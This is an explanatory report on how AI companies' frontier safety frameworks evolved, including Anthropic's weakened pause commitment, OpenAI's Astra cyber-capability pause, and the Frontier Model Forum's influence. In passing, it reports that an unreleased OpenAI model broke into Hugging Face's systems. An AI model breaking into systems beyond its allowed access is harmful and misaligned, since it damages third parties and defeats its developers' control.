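Anthropic made the largest change to a halting clause. From the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy through version 2.2, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional commitment.

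The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable, roughly, if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress.

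- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The most likely situation is probably a third one, in which Anthropic could have several close competitors, some of them careless. It would then have no commitment to stop. There is also no automatic pause for a less capable model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. For such models, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic may still choose to pause in other circumstances.

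Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

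Many outsiders saw this as a broken promise, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth much. Part of the complaint was that Anthropic's employees had privately described the old policy as binding, which would have given people good reason to rely on it.

These critics were mainly accusing Anthropic of abandoning its own policy. Whether it also broke the Seoul pledge depends on the part of the pledge. Anthropic published the new text, a list of changes and its reasons, so it complied with the rule on revisions more fully than most signatories. It also added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. But commitment IV has no exception for competition, and a company that may continue because its rivals are continuing has not promised to stop when it cannot keep the risk below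 its own threshold.

Stelling and colleagues had warned in 2025 that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the leading companies' frameworks were more complete than before but had "weak teeth", and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide. The institute praised the detail of Anthropic's framework and advised the company to reverse changes made in version 3.0.

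### Have members followed their frameworks?

Most of the public evidence on this comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several lapses under its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged the risk minimal. It then loosened some of the rules it had failed to meet. For example, it doubled the interval between tests to six months because it had found that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Anthropic may well be right about that, but the change also shows how a company can resolve a breach by changing the rule.

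OpenAI faced a harder test in August 2026, when it had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level even during development. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

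This is good evidence that a member can interrupt development even when it stands to lose a lot by doing so. It is weaker evidence that the framework worked as intended, because OpenAI was responding to a break-in as well as a threshold warning, and it admitted that it had not monitored all training runs in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later the company released the model with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly stronger protections. The framework allows release if the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI itself decided whether they were. By then it had also decided to rewrite the framework, most of which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) traced back to 2023.

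There is also a dispute about whether OpenAI kept the staff to carry out its framework, which bears on commitment VI's promise of assigned roles and sufficient resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

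## Did the briefs guide the frameworks?

The Forum offered its briefs as guidance, but there is little public evidence that they changed what any company wrote. The Components brief appeared early enough to help Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the three members that still had to write a framework. The Thresholds brief came too late to have much effect on any company's first version.

### Guidance with three months to spare

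The Frontier Model Forum's *Safety Frameworks Workstream* page lists the group's aims, which include establishing best practices for developing frameworks and providing guidance on implementing them. The Components brief stated a more modest ultimate aim of informing public debate, though the Forum also hoped to help companies that were creating their own frameworks.

Three months is a short time for a large company to agree on a public document of this kind, so Meta, Microsoft and Amazon may have started drafting before the brief came out. The brief recorded a consensus among the Forum's members, so these companies presumably already knew roughly what it would contain. This is the best argument that the Forum influenced them, though the influence would have come more from the discussions behind the brief than from the brief itself. Those discussions were private, so outsiders cannot tell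 who persuaded whom.

The frameworks could also have influenced the brief. A member that had already decided what to put in its framework could have argued for putting the same thing in the brief. The Forum drew on frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already published, so those companies did not need to make that argument.

The direction of influence is clearer for the Thresholds brief. The Frontier Model Forum took its account of outcome-based thresholds from the framework of Meta, one of its members.

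The Forum also hosted a side event at the Paris summit, "Securing the Future of AI: Harmonizing Frameworks and Approaches". Ten panellists discussed best practices for writing frameworks, open questions about their design, and steps towards aligning standards globally. The deadline had arrived by then, so the event could influence later versions of the frameworks but hardly the first ones.

In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum claimed a "key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". This is generous, because METR had set out the idea and Anthropic had published the first policy by September 2023, more than a year before the Components brief. Three of the Forum's founding members did pioneer these frameworks, but as individual companies.

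### Whom the companies credited

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* thanks METR for feedback during its development, which is direct evidence that an outside organisation other than the Forum commented on a member's first framework. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) traces its "genesis" to the Seoul commitments.

Neither statement rules out help from the Forum, because a company might not think to thank an industry body for a document the company itself had helped write. A mention of the Forum in a framework would not prove its influence either, because a company can cite a brief to support decisions it has already made. Drafts written before and after November 2024, or the people who wrote them, could provide better evidence.

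There is more evidence that people outside the Forum knew about the Components brief. METR lists it among the resources on its index of company frameworks, beside METR's own guide and an article on the shortcomings of existing frameworks. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* cited the brief in January 2025, before the summit. But researchers' citations do not show that any company consulted the brief while drafting its framework.

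METR also offers to talk with developers that are considering a framework, and it has written example drafts, including one for companies whose models have not yet reached the frontier. It describes these drafts as illustrations, not recommendations.

### The competing guides

A company writing its first framework in late 2024 had at least one good alternative to the Components brief. METR published its guide, *Common Elements*, on 29 August 2024, the same day that the Forum announced its work on frameworks and ten weeks before the brief came out. METR updated the guide in November. It included excerpts from the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies, so a company could see how each had worded a particular commitment.

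The Components brief has no such excerpts. The Frontier Model Forum referred readers to METR's guide for examples in a footnote, so even a company that started with the Forum's list might have taken its wording from the policies METR had collected.

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), another guide, came too late to be much help before the Paris summit. The 38-page paper summarises the views of companies, governments and researchers, and divides a framework into three areas: identifying and assessing risks, mitigating them, and governance. Buhl and colleagues submitted it to a preprint server on 5 February 2025, five days before the summit opened, when Meta and Google DeepMind had already published their frameworks. Its catalogue number dates from March, so other companies could have used it in time only if they had seen a draft.

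All this guidance came from much the same sources. METR compared the three early policies, the Forum used those policies and the Seoul commitments, and Buhl and colleagues surveyed existing thinking more widely. A new framework with thresholds, security for model weights and a process for updates would match any of the guides, even if its writers had read only Anthropic's policy and the Seoul commitments. Shared features therefore can't show which guide a company used, or whether it used one at all.

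Features on which the guides differ are more informative, and they give a mixed picture.

- **Autonomy.** METR's guide included autonomy among the risks, but the Components brief left it off the core list. Microsoft and Amazon both covered automated AI research, so on this point they went beyond the Forum's advice. Meta stayed within it.
- **Drawing out a model's abilities.** METR's guide includes a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities during tests, so that the results do not understate the danger. The Components brief does not mention this, although the Forum's December 2024 taxonomy of evaluations describes tests with a similar purpose. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all included it.
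- **Halting.** Amazon's promise to halt only deployment fits the table in the Components brief but not METR's guide, which has conditions for halting development too. This is the closest match between the brief's unusual wording and a new framework, but Amazon could easily have reached the same position by itself, since a narrower promise costs a company less.

The Components brief discussed only capability and risk thresholds, so Meta's outcome-based thresholds did not come from it. Meta's choice shows that at least one member felt free to depart from the common design.

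### Did membership make a difference?

If the Forum influenced its members, the frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon should resemble the early policies more closely than the frameworks of companies outside the Forum do. METR's December 2025 comparison allows a rough check, because it records which of nine common elements appear in each of the twelve frameworks. The table leaves out Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI because METR derived the elements from their policies.

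| Element | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon (out of 3) | Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 3 | 3 |
| Security for model weights | 3 | 5 |
| Deployment mitigations | 3 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 3 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 2 | 3 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | 3 | 1 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 3 | 3 |
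| Accountability | 3 | 6 |
| Process for updates | 3 | 6 |

The three members have 26 of 27 possible elements (96%), while the six non-members have 36 of 54 (67%). This difference is consistent with the Forum's work having helped, but there are other explanations. The members are very large companies with more staff to write such documents, and at least one of them had advice from METR. Magic's policy cannot have followed the Components brief, because the Forum cited that policy in the brief.

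G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, has all nine elements, one more than Amazon. Evidently, a company could produce a framework that is complete by METR's measure without belonging to the Forum. The count also doesn't measure quality, so a vague threshold scores the same as a precise one.

### The Forum's guidance after Paris

In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found a growing consensus on the high-level structure of frameworks but "significant variation" in how companies implemented them. The variation shows how much the Components brief had left for companies to decide. It does not quite show that the brief had failed, since the brief dealt mainly with structure and allowed for other approaches. The Forum argued that more uniform practice would make expectations clearer and allow outsiders to compare companies.

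It therefore began a series of technical reports, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists with their dates. They take up the parts of a framework in more detail:

- *Frontier Capability Assessments* (22 April 2025) covers methods for determining whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The Components brief had only asked companies to describe their plans for this.
- The report on risk taxonomy and thresholds (18 June 2025) describes the use of two thresholds in sequence. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledged there that methods for assessing autonomous behaviour were still evolving.
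- *Frontier Mitigations* (30 June 2025) deals with safeguards. When it introduced the series, the Forum described these as several layers of defence, including refusals of harmful requests, monitoring, and checks that the protections work against sophisticated adversaries.
- *Third-Party Assessments* (4 August 2025) turns to the role of outsiders, which the Components brief had left for later.
- *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (13 February 2026) deals with a single area of risk.

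The report on third parties addressed a real gap, though other researchers had worked on it first. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, May 2025) found that there seemed to be no practical guidance on how an outsider could check whether a company was following its framework, and offered some. In the minimal version of the review, a large accounting firm would compare the framework with public documents and organisation charts, and the company would announce only that a review had taken place. In the most demanding version, accountants and specialists would examine internal reports and technical systems every year, and the company would publish a summary and delay certain actions until it complied in key areas.

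Homewood and colleagues distinguished compliance reviews from reviews of a framework's quality. A company with a weak framework could pass a compliance review because it had promised little. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to compliance reviews, so a non-member, G42, was again among the first.

It is hard to tell whether the Forum's work on biological risks guided the industry or described what it was already doing. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published on 12 May 2025, reported an emerging consensus on a core threshold, but several members' thresholds were already similar by then. In the excerpts METR collected, OpenAI's high threshold concerns meaningful help that lets people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats, which is close to part of Microsoft's definition of a high-risk model. Both companies had published these definitions before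 the Forum's brief.

The brief therefore cannot have produced that agreement, but the meetings that led to the brief might have contributed. The Frontier Model Forum held regular working groups in which its members and outside specialists discussed threats, tests, thresholds and safeguards for biology. If the Forum did influence frameworks, it may well have done so through these discussions, which would leave little trace in published documents.

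By 2026 the Forum's publications had shifted to subjects such as the security of AI agents, incident reporting and distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's outputs. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the Forum published only one technical report on frameworks, the cyber report. No title on its list deals mainly with companies' internal governance, even though Stelling and colleagues had found the widest gap between typical and best practice there.

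### Laws and codes that require frameworks

Some of the guidance now comes from public authorities. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. In the passage METR quotes, it also requires them to describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and it allows them to use several tiers of thresholds.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act, is more specific about thresholds. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must refer to a model's capabilities, although companies may add other measures such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached, a requirement with no equivalent in the Components brief.

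Parts of the European code and the Californian law resemble the Forum's work, but their wording does not show whether the drafters drew on it. The code's emphasis on capabilities matches the Forum's preference in the Thresholds brief, but nine of the twelve companies with frameworks already used capability thresholds, so the drafters could have taken the idea from many places. The Californian law uses the term "frontier AI framework", which the Forum adopted in its technical reports, but Meta had used it as the title of its own framework in February 2025.

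California's Senate Bill 53 makes such guidance more important. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that broke its own framework risked its reputation. The Californian law requires the company to comply with its framework, but the company still writes the framework and chooses the thresholds. This gives companies a reason to promise less or to use vaguer words, unless the law or a respected standard sets a minimum.

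### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all founders of the Forum, were planning a separate body that might set such a standard. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI had confirmed the work. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that an organisation test the most powerful systems before release. He wanted it modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself.

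According to the report Stan relayed later that month, the companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its enforcement powers were unclear.

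In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, 李 added that the new authority would specify how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they had already made. That overlaps with the job the Forum took on after Seoul. But 李 wrote that the new body would have more power than the Forum to enforce standards and might take a direct part in testing.

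李 did not report why the three companies had not given this role to the Forum. One reason may be money. Hassabis said that funding would have to be "substantial" to attract technical staff and pay for large-scale testing, and the Forum's 2025 revenue was $3 million. Another may be the difficulty of getting the Forum's members to agree. 李 reported that the White House plan had stalled after the heads of Meta and NVIDIA publicly opposed it, and Meta is a member of the Forum. The three companies already want a stricter body and could move faster without having to persuade the other members.

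A smaller group would, however, strengthen an old objection. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and The Straits Times quoted him as asking who writes the rules and who gets to take part. Cohere was not a Forum member, so the consensus recorded in the Components brief did not include it. 李 also cited a person who had worked with the Forum and doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. This person thought companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to respond to public concern about risk.
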